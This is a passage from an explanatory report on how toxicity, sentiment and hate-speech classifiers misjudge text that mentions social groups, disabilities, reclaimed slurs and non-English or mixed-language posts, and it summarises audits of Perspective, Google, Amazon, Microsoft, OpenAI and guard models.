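- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless comments that do. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless comments that don't mention the group with toxic comments that do. A low value warns of false negatives.

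Suppose a classifier gives 16 comments these invented scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention gay people | 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 |
| Other comments | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

Every toxic comment about gay people scores above every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is a perfect 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC compares the four toxic comments in the bottom row with the four harmless ones in the top row, which makes 16 pairs. The toxic comment at 0.60 scores higher than one harmless comment, the one at 0.70 higher than two, the one at 0.80 higher than three and the one at 0.90 higher than all four. The toxic comment scores higher in 10 of the 16 pairs, so the BPSN AUC is about 0.63.

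The ordinary AUC for all 16 comments is high, at 0.91. But a threshold of 0.55, which catches every toxic comment, also flags three of the four harmless comments about gay people and none of the other harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.87 avoids flagging any harmless comments but misses three of the eight toxic ones.

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare Perspective's first version with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless examples. On the template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". A value of 0.43 is worse than guessing and means that the first version scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" above a toxic sentence about some other group more often than not. Its subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so it could distinguish insults to gay people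 from neutral remarks about them, but it scored both too high.

The sixth version still gave high scores to harmless sentences containing "gay". Retraining had moved most of them below the toxic sentences, but another of the paper's measures, which compares harmless sentences with each other, implies that a harmless sentence containing "gay" outscored one about another group roughly 97% of the time.

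Borkan and colleagues then tested the classifier on real comments. Jigsaw had people label 1.8 million comments for toxicity, and 450,000 of those for the groups they mentioned. About 28% of the comments that mentioned gay people were toxic, compared with 8% overall, so the imbalance also existed outside Wikipedia. The sixth version of the classifier did better than the first on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its examples, but its results changed little across comments of all lengths. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve even on short comments, because Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups.

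Perspective continued to score simple sentences differently depending on the group they named. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported a score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence with "French man" in place of "Black woman". The two versions differ in gender as well as race and nationality, so the example doesn't show which difference changed the score. The 32% score is also below the 0.8 threshold that Coral once used by default, so the comment would pass.

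Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions or keeping a full public record of changes. According to Hartmann and colleagues' history of the tool, researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts and found that about 10,000 had moved from toxic to harmless, while 232 had moved the other way. Scores from 2017 or 2019 are therefore a poor guide to what the tool returns now.

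### Group names in sentiment scores

Motherboard's news article *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) describes the best-known test of a commercial sentiment service. It reported that Google Cloud's service rated "I'm Christian" as positive, "I'm a Sikh" as more positive and "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative. The service also rated being homosexual as negative and being a dog as neutral.

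Other outlets tested the service, which scores sentiment from -1 to 1. PinkNews' *Google's new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017) reported scores of 0.1 for "I'm straight", -0.4 for "I'm homosexual", -0.2 for "gay people" and -0.1 for "gay bar". Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) reported a neutral 0 for "I'm straight", -0.2 for "I'm gay" and -0.4 for "I'm homosexual".

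Google suggests 0.25 as a starting cut-off for "clearly positive". A customer who used -0.25 as the matching cut-off for negative would have labelled "I'm homosexual" negative and the other phrases neutral. The reporters chose a handful of sentences, so their scores show that the fault existed but not how often it affected real posts. Google apologized and promised to correct "this specific case".

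#### Names and gender

Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran a much larger test on research models in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). They wrote eleven templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was heartbreaking", and produced 8,640 sentences by filling the blanks with first names common among African Americans or European Americans, or with pairs such as "my mom" and "my dad". They then gave the sentences to the entrants in a research competition on emotion in tweets, without telling them what the sentences were for.

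Fifty teams sent in 219 sets of scores. Of these, 36 rated how positive each sentence was, and the rest rated the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness. Most systems treated the names differently:

| | Sentiment (36 systems) | Anger (46 systems) | Sadness (46 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores with African American names | 4 | 28 | 35 |
| Higher scores with European American names | 29 | 7 | 5 |
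| No significant difference | 3 | 11 | 6 |

Of the 36 sentiment systems, 22 scored sentences about women more positively than sentences about men, and 9 did the opposite.

The gaps were consistent but mostly tiny, with average differences of 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Where African American names lowered the sentiment score, the average drop was about 0.01, which would rarely change a label. The largest gap in the gender comparisons was 0.34, enough to turn a neutral sentence negative. The race comparisons averaged the scores over all twenty names in each group, so they could not show whether any one name caused a large drop.

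A basic model trained only on the competition's tweets showed race gaps of less than 0.002. Many teams had added emotion word lists or models trained on other text, which may account for much of the difference, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad lacked the information to check.

#### Disability

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and other Google researchers tested Perspective and Google Cloud's sentiment service on mentions of disability. Perspective gave "I am a person with mental illness" a toxicity score of 0.62 and "I am a deaf person" 0.44, compared with 0.03 for "I am a tall person". It also gave a statement of support, "I will fight for people with mental illnesses", a score of 0.54, compared with 0.14 for "I will fight for people".

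The effect was far smaller in ordinary writing. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with one of 56 phrases for a disabled person. Phrases that disability and anti-discrimination organizations recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the toxicity score by an average of 0.007. Phrases that they advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. These averages may include large jumps in a few sentences, and some disabilities had more effect than others. Even so, the contrast with the short examples suggests that the score for a five-word sentence is a poor guide to how much a phrase changes the score of a typical comment.

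Hutchinson and colleagues found mixed results for the sentiment service, with several recommended phrases lowering the score. They also found a likely cause in Jigsaw's public training data. Among 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic, and the comments were unusually likely to mention homelessness, guns and drugs. A sentiment model could learn the same negative associations even from text that contains no insults.

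Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, retested Google's sentiment service on disability, along with several open tools. They inserted words into ten templates, such as "My [group] neighbour has a butterfly garden", and compared the scores with those for sentences without such a word.

| Average change in sentiment score | Clinical terms ("hearing loss", "depression") | Everyday terms ("deaf", "autistic") | Common adjectives ("good", "new") |
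|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | -0.04 | -0.02 | -0.05 |
| VADER | -0.25 | -0.05 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | -0.21 | -0.04 |
| DistilBERT | -0.13 | -0.15 | -0.05 |

Venkit and colleagues concluded that every tool was biased against disabled people. The template results don't support that conclusion for Google, whose scores fell at least as much when the inserted word was an ordinary adjective. In sentences adapted from Reddit and Twitter, Google's average was -0.09 with clinical terms and -0.03 with common adjectives, a small difference. The word-list tools had clearer problems. TextBlob scored "My neighbour is a blind person" at -0.50 and "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0. VADER's drop on clinical terms may come from words such as "depression", "loss" and "disorder", which are negative in most other contexts.

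This retest did not include the sentences about religion and sexual orientation that embarrassed Google in 2017. It also predates the service's PaLM-based preview version.

### An audit of five commercial services

The most thorough test of commercial products covers toxicity and hate speech. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues used four English datasets to send more than five million queries to Perspective and the moderation services of Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI. Civil Comments contains long comments from news sites, where the abuse is mostly explicit. HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen concentrate on stereotypes and implied insults.

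The table gives each service's false positive rate, then its false negative rate. It leaves out OpenAI's result on ToxiGen because the published accuracy does not match the published error rates.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Cloud | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
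| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | – |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

No service did well on all four datasets. Amazon made few mistakes on Civil Comments but missed half the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. Google missed little explicit abuse but flagged more than half of the harmless texts in three of the four datasets. Perspective had an advantage on Civil Comments, which was published by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer. Its AUC there was 0.97, close to the figures in Jigsaw's documentation, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three.

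#### Results by group

To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues mixed texts about one group with an equal number from the whole dataset and calculated each classifier's AUC on the mixture. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored 0.90 for texts about women, 0.81 for texts about Jewish people and 0.73 for texts about LGBTQ+ people. Microsoft scored 0.71 for women and 0.49 for LGBTQ+ people, which is no better than guessing. Google scored 0.76 for women, 0.49 for Jewish people and 0.41 for disabled people.

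Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people as toxic, although only half of the 400 were. At least 185 of the flagged texts must have been harmless, so a moderator would have learned almost nothing from the flag except that the text was about Jewish people.

The audit's method may have contributed to this result. Some of the categories that Google's service scores, such as "Religion & Belief" and "Health", describe topics rather than harms. Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score among the categories that best matched each dataset. Their appendix lists all of Google's categories but doesn't mark which ones they used. If "Religion & Belief" was among them, a neutral sentence about Judaism could have counted as toxic because of its subject. In that case, a customer who used only the "Toxic" score might see far fewer false alarms.

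#### Swapping the group names

Comparing error rates can't prove that a group's name caused the errors, because some groups' texts may be harder to judge. The audit therefore also changed one word at a time. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) introduced this measure in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, where they observed that toxicity classifiers treated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless.

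Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 words for marginalized groups with words for a dominant group, such as "Muslim" with "Christian" and "Black" with "white". They made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. In one pair, "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the five services, while "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36.

Words for LGBTQ+ people raised the score in every service and both sets of sentences. "Gay" raised it most, by an average of 0.24. Amazon's scores rose most with words for Muslims and Jews, but only in harmless sentences, because the rest of the text in hateful ones had already raised the score. OpenAI's scores changed least. Words for Latino people often scored lower than their "white" counterparts, and "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, compared with 0.33 for "Being White is fun". Because "white" can also raise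 a score, a word for a dominant group is not a neutral baseline.

Swapping words in real posts can also produce nonsense. One HateXplain post complains about Muslim immigration and what the Muslim world is doing to Christians. The altered version complains about what the Christian world is doing to Christians. The template sentences avoid this problem but are only about five words long, so a single word affects the score more than it would in most posts.

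The swaps did not reproduce Google's extreme results. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" made little difference to Google's scores, and Hartmann and colleagues could not fully explain why. A "Religion & Belief" category would explain the small difference, since both words would trigger it equally.

#### Which words caused the errors

Finally, the audit used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. SHAP hides different combinations of words, sends each version to the service and calculates how the score changes when a given word is present. This took over a million queries, so the researchers applied it only to HateXplain and ToxiGen texts that the services had misclassified.

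Harmless texts that the services flagged often contained group names. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 were identity terms. "Gay" was among the top five for Google, Microsoft and Perspective on HateXplain, and "Jews" was among the top five for OpenAI.

Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Counter-speech, in which people quote or criticize hate to oppose it, made up another 6% to 9% for each service. These are shares of each service's false positives, so a service with few false positives can have a high share. The two researchers also used the SHAP results when choosing categories, so the two kinds of evidence are not independent.

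#### What has changed since

Perspective and Microsoft's Content Moderator are being retired. The 2024 audit tested OpenAI's text-moderation-001, but OpenAI's current service uses a newer family of models called omni-moderation, according to Hartmann and colleagues' history of Perspective. The Google service they audited ran on PaLM 2, a 2023 language model. Amazon did not disclose its model's version or date, so customers can't tell from the audit whether today's model is the same.

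### Reclaimed slurs and mock insults

Classifiers learn to treat a neutral word such as "gay" as a sign of toxicity because it often appears in toxic text in the training data. A slur is an insult in most of its uses, so a classifier has good reason to flag it, but it makes a mistake when it flags members of the targeted group using the word among themselves. Some LGBTQ+ communities also trade mock insults as play and as practice for dealing with real hostility.

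In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts had higher toxicity levels than white nationalists' accounts. The researchers read the tweets and found that Perspective had often rated words as offensive when they had a different meaning in LGBTQ+ speech.

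The comparison with white nationalists does not measure an error rate. Perspective estimates whether readers will find a comment rude, and a white nationalist can argue politely for an appalling policy. A low toxicity score for such a tweet may be correct, even though a site would have good reason to remove it. An account's average score also doesn't show how many of its tweets would cross a site's threshold, or how many of those were harmless.

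The choice of accounts also matters because drag queens are performers, many of them known for elaborate insults, and their tweets probably contain more insults than those of most LGBTQ+ people. Some readers who didn't know the two people involved would find a mock insult rude, so by Perspective's own definition, a high score might accurately predict how strangers would react. The individual tweets are stronger evidence, because the researchers could see that a word was friendly and that Perspective had scored it as an attack.

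The 2025 audit found the same fault in other products. In the sample that Hartmann and colleagues read, reclaimed words accounted for 10% of OpenAI's false positives, 6% of Amazon's and 4% of Microsoft's. "Queer" and a common form of the n-word were among the words that pushed harmless texts over the threshold. They found no such cases for Google or Perspective, although HateCheck, a behavioural test, had earlier shown that Perspective performed poorly on reclaimed slurs. The sample of Perspective's errors was small, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence that the problem had gone.

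Extra training examples can solve only part of this problem. A classifier that receives only the text must give a slur the same score whether it comes from a friend or a stalker. Distinguishing the two would require information about who is speaking, to whom, and what came before. That would mean collecting more personal data, possibly including a user's race or sexual orientation. Hartmann and colleagues note in their history of Perspective that the people most exposed to the risk of such data collection are often those least able to bear it.

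### Hate without marked words

The services that flag harmless mentions of a group also miss hateful text that doesn't use familiar words. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur, a swear word or the name of a racial group.

The error rates show how much harder this is to detect than explicit abuse. Amazon missed 8% of the toxic texts in Civil Comments and 52% of those in ToxiGen. Microsoft missed 28% and 64%, and Perspective missed 21% and 75%. Perspective wrongly flagged almost none of ToxiGen's harmless sentences, so a site that looked only at complaints about wrongful removals might think it was working well. Google missed the fewest hateful sentences, 36%, but flagged 39% of the harmless ones.

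In the audit's word-level analysis, the pleasant words "lucky", "brave", "health" and "respect" lowered the scores of hateful sentences. Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of the hateful sentences that the services missed, and classed 19% to 28% of them, depending on the service, as implicit hate. In another 8% to 15%, the writer referred to the group by an unusual name or altered spelling that the service failed to recognize. People can therefore evade moderation by choosing a new code word.

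Adding harmless examples that contain identity terms, as Jigsaw did, may stop "gay" from raising a score, but it can't train a model to recognize implied hate without hateful examples of that kind.

Some of the misses may not be mistakes. The researchers who read them thought that 7% to 12% of each service's sample was not hateful, despite the dataset's label, and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. ToxiGen also tests detection of hate speech, whereas Perspective scored toxicity. A calm statement of contempt for a group may be hate speech without being rude enough to count as toxic under Jigsaw's definition. This difference is a fair defence of Perspective's scores, but it does not justify relying on them to find hate speech.

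## Text in languages other than English

A company can score non-English text in three ways. It can train a model on labelled examples in the same language. It can use a multilingual model, which is trained on text in many languages but may get all its sentiment or toxicity labels in one of them, usually English. Or it can translate each text into English and score the translation.

A model trained in the language of the text can handle only the kinds of text in its training examples. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) reports that only a handful of languages have large sets of labelled examples. A multilingual model can carry associations from one language into another. Translating text before scoring it can change its sentiment, even when the translation is correct. For example, the Japanese word "gaijin" means roughly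 "foreigner" but sounds more negative.

### Translating first

In *Is it Great or Terrible?*, Saadany and Orăsan (2020) studied Google Translate's translations of Arabic book reviews from Goodreads. Arabic reviewers often mix standard Arabic with their own dialect, which in these reviews was mostly Egyptian. The word "rahiba" means "terrible" in standard Arabic but often "great" in dialect. One reviewer wrote that a novel was great and its only flaw was the last part. Google Translate returned "The narration is terrible, its only flaw is the last part".

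Saadany and Orăsan ran about 13,000 translated sentences through Microsoft's sentiment service and compared the scores with the reviewers' star ratings. The service scored about 4,000 sentences as negative although the reviewer had given four or five stars, and about 2,000 as positive although the reviewer had given one or two. These figures overstate the translation errors because the researchers had cut long reviews into pieces of up to 20 words, and a five-star review can contain a complaint. The service may also have misjudged some accurate translations.

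The researchers therefore read 1,000 of the mismatched sentences and found five kinds of translation error.

| Cause | What the reviewer meant | Google Translate's version |
|---|---|---|
| A word with opposite meanings | a great novel | a terrible narration |
| Missing vowel marks | the nicest thing I've read | the envelope of what I read |
| An idiom | a funny book | a light-shaded book |
| A dialect word | "great" or "silly" | "Hayel" or "Abit", as if it were a name |
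| Negation in dialect | I didn't like the hero's weak character | I admire the hero's weak character |

Saadany and Orăsan estimated how common these errors were by searching the whole collection for frequent examples of each kind. When words like "rahiba" had a positive sense, Google Translate made them negative about 65% of the time. It also mistranslated almost every instance of the idioms and dialect expressions.

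Saadany and Orăsan describe earlier, more favorable studies of this approach, in which sentiment classifiers did well on machine-translated text that misled human readers. A classifier can learn from bad translations if the mistakes are consistent, so one trained on translated Arabic reviews could learn that "terrible" is often praise. An English sentiment service trained on ordinary English reviews would not have those examples to learn from. Their study is also six years old, and its error rates may not hold for current translation software.

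### One model for many languages

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether multilingual sentiment models treat social groups less fairly than models trained on a single language. They used Kiritchenko and Mohammad's English template sentences and similar ones in German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in the person mentioned. The researchers chose groups to suit each language. The Japanese sentences, for example, mentioned Koreans, and the Spanish ones used first names common among immigrants. In Chinese, they tested only gender.

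The researchers compared three kinds of model, all of which predicted one to five stars:

- The first learned the language from text in that language alone, then learned sentiment from 200,000 reviews in it.
- The second learned from text in many languages, then from the same 200,000 reviews.
- The third learned from text in many languages, then from more than two million English reviews. It had no sentiment labels in the language it was tested on, which makes this the cheapest option for a company entering a new market.

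The models that used both multilingual text and English reviews were usually more biased than the monolingual models, despite having ten times as many reviews. In most cases, bias rose when the researchers switched to multilingual text, before they used any English reviews. In German, this switch caused a large jump in bias against immigrant groups, and the model often gave sentences about them the lowest score. In Spanish, though, the English reviews caused most of the increase in bias against immigrants.

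Multilingual training increased gender bias in English, Japanese and Chinese but reduced it in German and Spanish, whose grammar requires adjectives or articles to agree with a noun's gender. The bias did not always disadvantage women. In Japanese, the multilingual models scored sentences about men lower than sentences about women. Racial and anti-immigrant bias was more consistent in direction, as no model was biased against the majority group on average.

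An average can hide how serious individual errors are. In an example from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, an average gap of 0.12 stars could mean that 12 in every 100 reviews mentioning a minority group lose one star, or that 3 in every 100 fall from five stars to one. The multilingual German and Chinese models made more of these extreme errors than the single-language models. All the models were about as accurate on ordinary reviews as models in earlier work, so a company that checked only accuracy would probably have missed the problem.

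These were small research models from before the era of chatbots, and the test sentences were artificial. *Bias Beyond English* (2023), a companion paper that introduced the non-English sentences, found that patterns of bias differed greatly between models, so the results may not carry over to a commercial product. All five languages are widely spoken and have plenty of text, but material for testing other languages is becoming available. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) describes a collection of posts and news in 17 African languages, labelled for emotions such as anger and joy.

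### Mixed languages and borrowed scripts

People who speak several languages often switch between them within a post, which linguists call code-switching. Many also write one language in the script of another, such as Hindi in Latin letters. Language detection can fail on such text before any scoring starts, as it can on African American English.

For *AfriHate* (2025), Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues collected tweets in 15 African languages. Twitter's search tool supported only two of them, Amharic and Tigrinya. Existing language detectors were often wrong about African-language posts, partly because writers mix languages and partly because some languages have more than one script, so the researchers had to train their own detector.

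Unfamiliar spelling also makes hate speech harder to catch. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) tested a research model on short sentences written by native speakers in ten languages. The model caught 86% of hateful Arabic sentences with unusual but accepted spellings, but only 61% of those in Arabizi, the Latin-letter Arabic used in chats. In Mandarin, it caught 89% of hateful sentences with a character swapped for one that sounds the same, and 76% of those written in pinyin, the Latin-letter form of Mandarin. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six tests of multilingual text to 28 tests in Hindi, and every model tested did very poorly on those six.

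At least one commercial product, Perspective, has shown the same weakness. In their history of the service, Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A site that removed comments scoring above any ordinary threshold would have removed the English insult and kept the Hindi one.

Researchers still know little about how often software misreads mixed-language posts. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) tested hate-speech detection in four Southeast Asian languages but wrote no sentences that deliberately mix languages, as Taglish mixes Tagalog and English. They say such mixing is common in the region and that people often use it to evade moderation.

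### Do higher scores mean more errors?

Perspective gives German tweets higher toxicity scores than tweets in other languages. This alone doesn't prove that the classifier is at fault, because German speakers might discuss angrier topics or be ruder on Twitter. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of language on the scores from the effect of content.

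In a random sample of 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, the median toxicity score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. When 10,000 German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines were machine-translated into English, the German version typically scored 0.085 higher than its translation.

Translation might have softened the insults, so the researchers also compared Italian tweets with their English translations. The scores were almost identical. When they translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher than the English ones. Softening can't explain that difference, because both were translations.

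Two further checks point to a fault in the software. More than 10% of the scores for tweets from the German-speaking countries were one of just ten values, identical to eight decimal places, while scores for tweets from the other countries were spread smoothly. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English summaries of the same articles, although most scores in both languages were near zero. The researchers looked for words or characters that might be the cause and found none.

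A site that removed every tweet scoring above 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. But nobody labelled the tweets, so the study doesn't show how many of those removals would have been mistakes. Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap in scores was widest for the highest-scoring German tweets, and conclude that Perspective overestimates those most. Part of that pattern would appear anyway, because selecting the highest German scores also selects tweets that Perspective happened to overrate.

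The fault could have misled researchers as well as moderators. Nogara and colleagues cite an earlier study that used Perspective on Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found German messages more toxic than English ones. Some or all of that difference may have come from Perspective.

#### Error rates on ordinary tweets

For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, all from one day in September 2022, and had three people label each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

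They then ranked the tweets by Perspective's score for "identity attack", its closest match to hate speech, and calculated the average precision. This is the share of hateful tweets from the top of the ranking down to each hateful tweet, averaged over all the hateful tweets. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one would get about 0.7%. The table also shows the best open model that others had trained for hate speech in each language.

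| Language | Perspective | Best trained open model |
|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| German | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Arabic | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| English | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| Turkish (not supported by Perspective) | 6.5% | 1.9% |

Results were generally better for European languages, but English did no better than Arabic. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this is because much of the hate in the English tweets was political, a kind that English training data seldom covers. The English result is uncertain, since only about 80 of the 20,000 tweets were hateful. Across the languages and countries they studied, models did better where the targets of hate in research datasets matched those on Twitter. The amount of labelled data made no clear difference.

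Perspective did better in German than in English here, which does not necessarily contradict Nogara and colleagues, because average precision depends only on how the scores rank the tweets. If Perspective raised every German score by the same amount, average precision would stay the same, but a site using one threshold for all languages would remove more German posts. The two studies also used different Perspective scores, so the fault they found in German may not affect "identity attack" at all.

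Performance also varied between countries that share a language. Perspective's average precision on English-language Twitter was 42.9% in India, 12.3% in the United States, 9.1% in Kenya and 8.6% in Nigeria. Customers in Nigeria can therefore infer very little about a classifier's performance on local text from a vendor's claim to support English.

### Too many flags or too few

A single model can flag too much in one language and too little in another. Röttger and colleagues trained a model on hate-speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, then tested it in ten languages. It wrongly flagged 56% of neutral Arabic sentences that named a social group and 51% of Hindi ones, compared with 11% of Polish ones. It missed 49% of hateful Polish sentences containing a slur, compared with 23% of Arabic ones. In Spanish it missed 57%, even though the model was trained on Spanish data.

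In every language tested, the model performed poorly on sentences that deny or condemn hate. It wrongly flagged about 90% of Arabic sentences that criticised hateful remarks and 72% of French sentences that negated a hateful statement, such as "Je ne déteste pas les blacks" ("I don't hate Black people").

Röttger and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank languages. Native speakers adapted the sentences to each language instead of translating them literally, so the sentences may be harder in some languages than in others. The results are also from 2022 and describe a research model. That model did better than Perspective's "identity attack" score in German, Italian and Portuguese, the three languages in which the researchers could compare them.

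#### Comparing software with native speakers

Comparing software with people who speak the language is one way to allow for differences in difficulty. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published in October 2026, does this for five open systems in 11 languages. The systems are a word list, a toxicity classifier and three "guard models", which are language models trained to spot unsafe requests to chatbots. The guard models are PolyGuard and two versions of Qwen3Guard, one small and one larger.

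The researchers reused sentences from Multilingual HateCheck and its English predecessor. They picked hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or open insults, and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as those that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The table shows each system's AUC for distinguishing the two, where 0.5 is chance. The word list and the native speakers gave only yes-or-no answers, so their figures are the average of two accuracies, one on hateful sentences and one on harmless sentences.

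| | Average of nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Individual native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system performed reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the native speakers set a low standard by labelling 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

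The larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic and Hindi. The gap between a model's best and worst language therefore grew, from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the larger one and 0.33 for PolyGuard. PolyGuard was trained on both Arabic and Hindi examples, so training on a language did not guarantee good results in it.

The Hindi results also show why it is risky to report only one kind of error. The word list stored its Hindi entries in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so it matched nothing in the Latin-letter sentences. Its false positive rate was 0%, but it missed every hateful sentence. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of the harmless Hindi sentences, its lowest rate in any language, but missed 77% of the hateful ones. An audit that counted only false positives would have ranked Hindi speakers as the best served.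 In Arabic, PolyGuard made both kinds of error unusually often. It flagged 69% of the harmless sentences, its highest rate, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, compared with at most 6% in the nine other languages.

Some gap in error rates between the best and worst languages will appear by chance. If a system's true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 sentences per language would typically show a gap of about 9 percentage points. The larger Qwen3Guard's miss rates for Hindi and English differed by 69 points, while chance would produce a gap of about 24. Its false positive rates differed by no more than chance would produce.

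The test used only the hardest kinds of sentence, so a score near 0.5 in Arabic does not mean a system would miss open abuse. The researchers also used the guard models for a task they weren't built for, and tested no commercial API. Two of the three authors are executives of Tuteliq, a company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it. They disclose that all three have an interest in the paper's argument that moderation should judge what a message does instead of its vocabulary.

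### Larger models and native-speaker data

Large general-purpose models have improved detection in some languages that older tools handled badly. Ng and colleagues tested models in eight languages: Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese, and four used in Singapore (Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the local English). They report F1, a score out of 100 that drops when a model misses hate or flags harmless text. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored between 80 and 89 in all eight. The small open model Llama 8B scored between 59 and 74. Larger and more expensive models did not always score higher. The large Chinese model DeepSeek did worse than Google's much smaller Gemma in seven of the eight languages.

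Most of the smaller models did worse in Tagalog than in the other three national languages, but o3 and Google's Gemini did worst in Thai. So the language a model handles worst depends on the model as well as on how much text exists in the language. Before extra training, the models were generally good at detecting threats and slurs but often flagged text that quoted hate to condemn it, much as the 2022 model had.

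Native speakers have knowledge that is hard to get from a dictionary. When Muhammad and colleagues searched for Hausa tweets using keywords thought to be hateful, most of the results were harmless. One reason was that some keywords change meaning by region. "Aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a word list compiled in the south would flag friendly messages from the north. The researchers recruited native speakers who knew the local culture to label the tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral.

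A model pretrained on text in African languages and then trained on the native speakers' labels had an average F1 of 78. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far larger model from 2024, scored about 62 with instructions alone and about 71 when the prompt included 20 labelled tweets, so the labels helped GPT-4o too.

The advantage of local training varied widely. The trained model outscored GPT-4o by 82 to 58 in isiXhosa and by 78 to 59 in Hausa, but GPT-4o scored higher in Yorùbá, by 71 to 59. The Yorùbá collection contained only 150 hateful tweets, and the trained model rarely identified hate correctly. GPT-4o also did better in Algerian Arabic, which had the smallest training set, about 700 tweets. A large general model may therefore be the better choice for a language with very few examples.

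Training on local data also helped on the random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues collected. A classifier trained on Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 30.9% on those from Nigeria, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. Part of that lead may come from shared definitions, because the people who labelled the test tweets followed instructions based partly on those used for the classifier's training data.

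Extra training can also make a model worse. Ng and colleagues trained nine open models on existing collections of social media posts. Gemma improved enough to beat o3 in Thai, Vietnamese and Singlish, but its score in Mandarin fell from 77 to 65. The researchers think the Mandarin training posts contained too few of the disguised spellings in the test. Ministral's score fell from 67 to 56 in Indonesian, where fewer than a third of the training posts were hateful.

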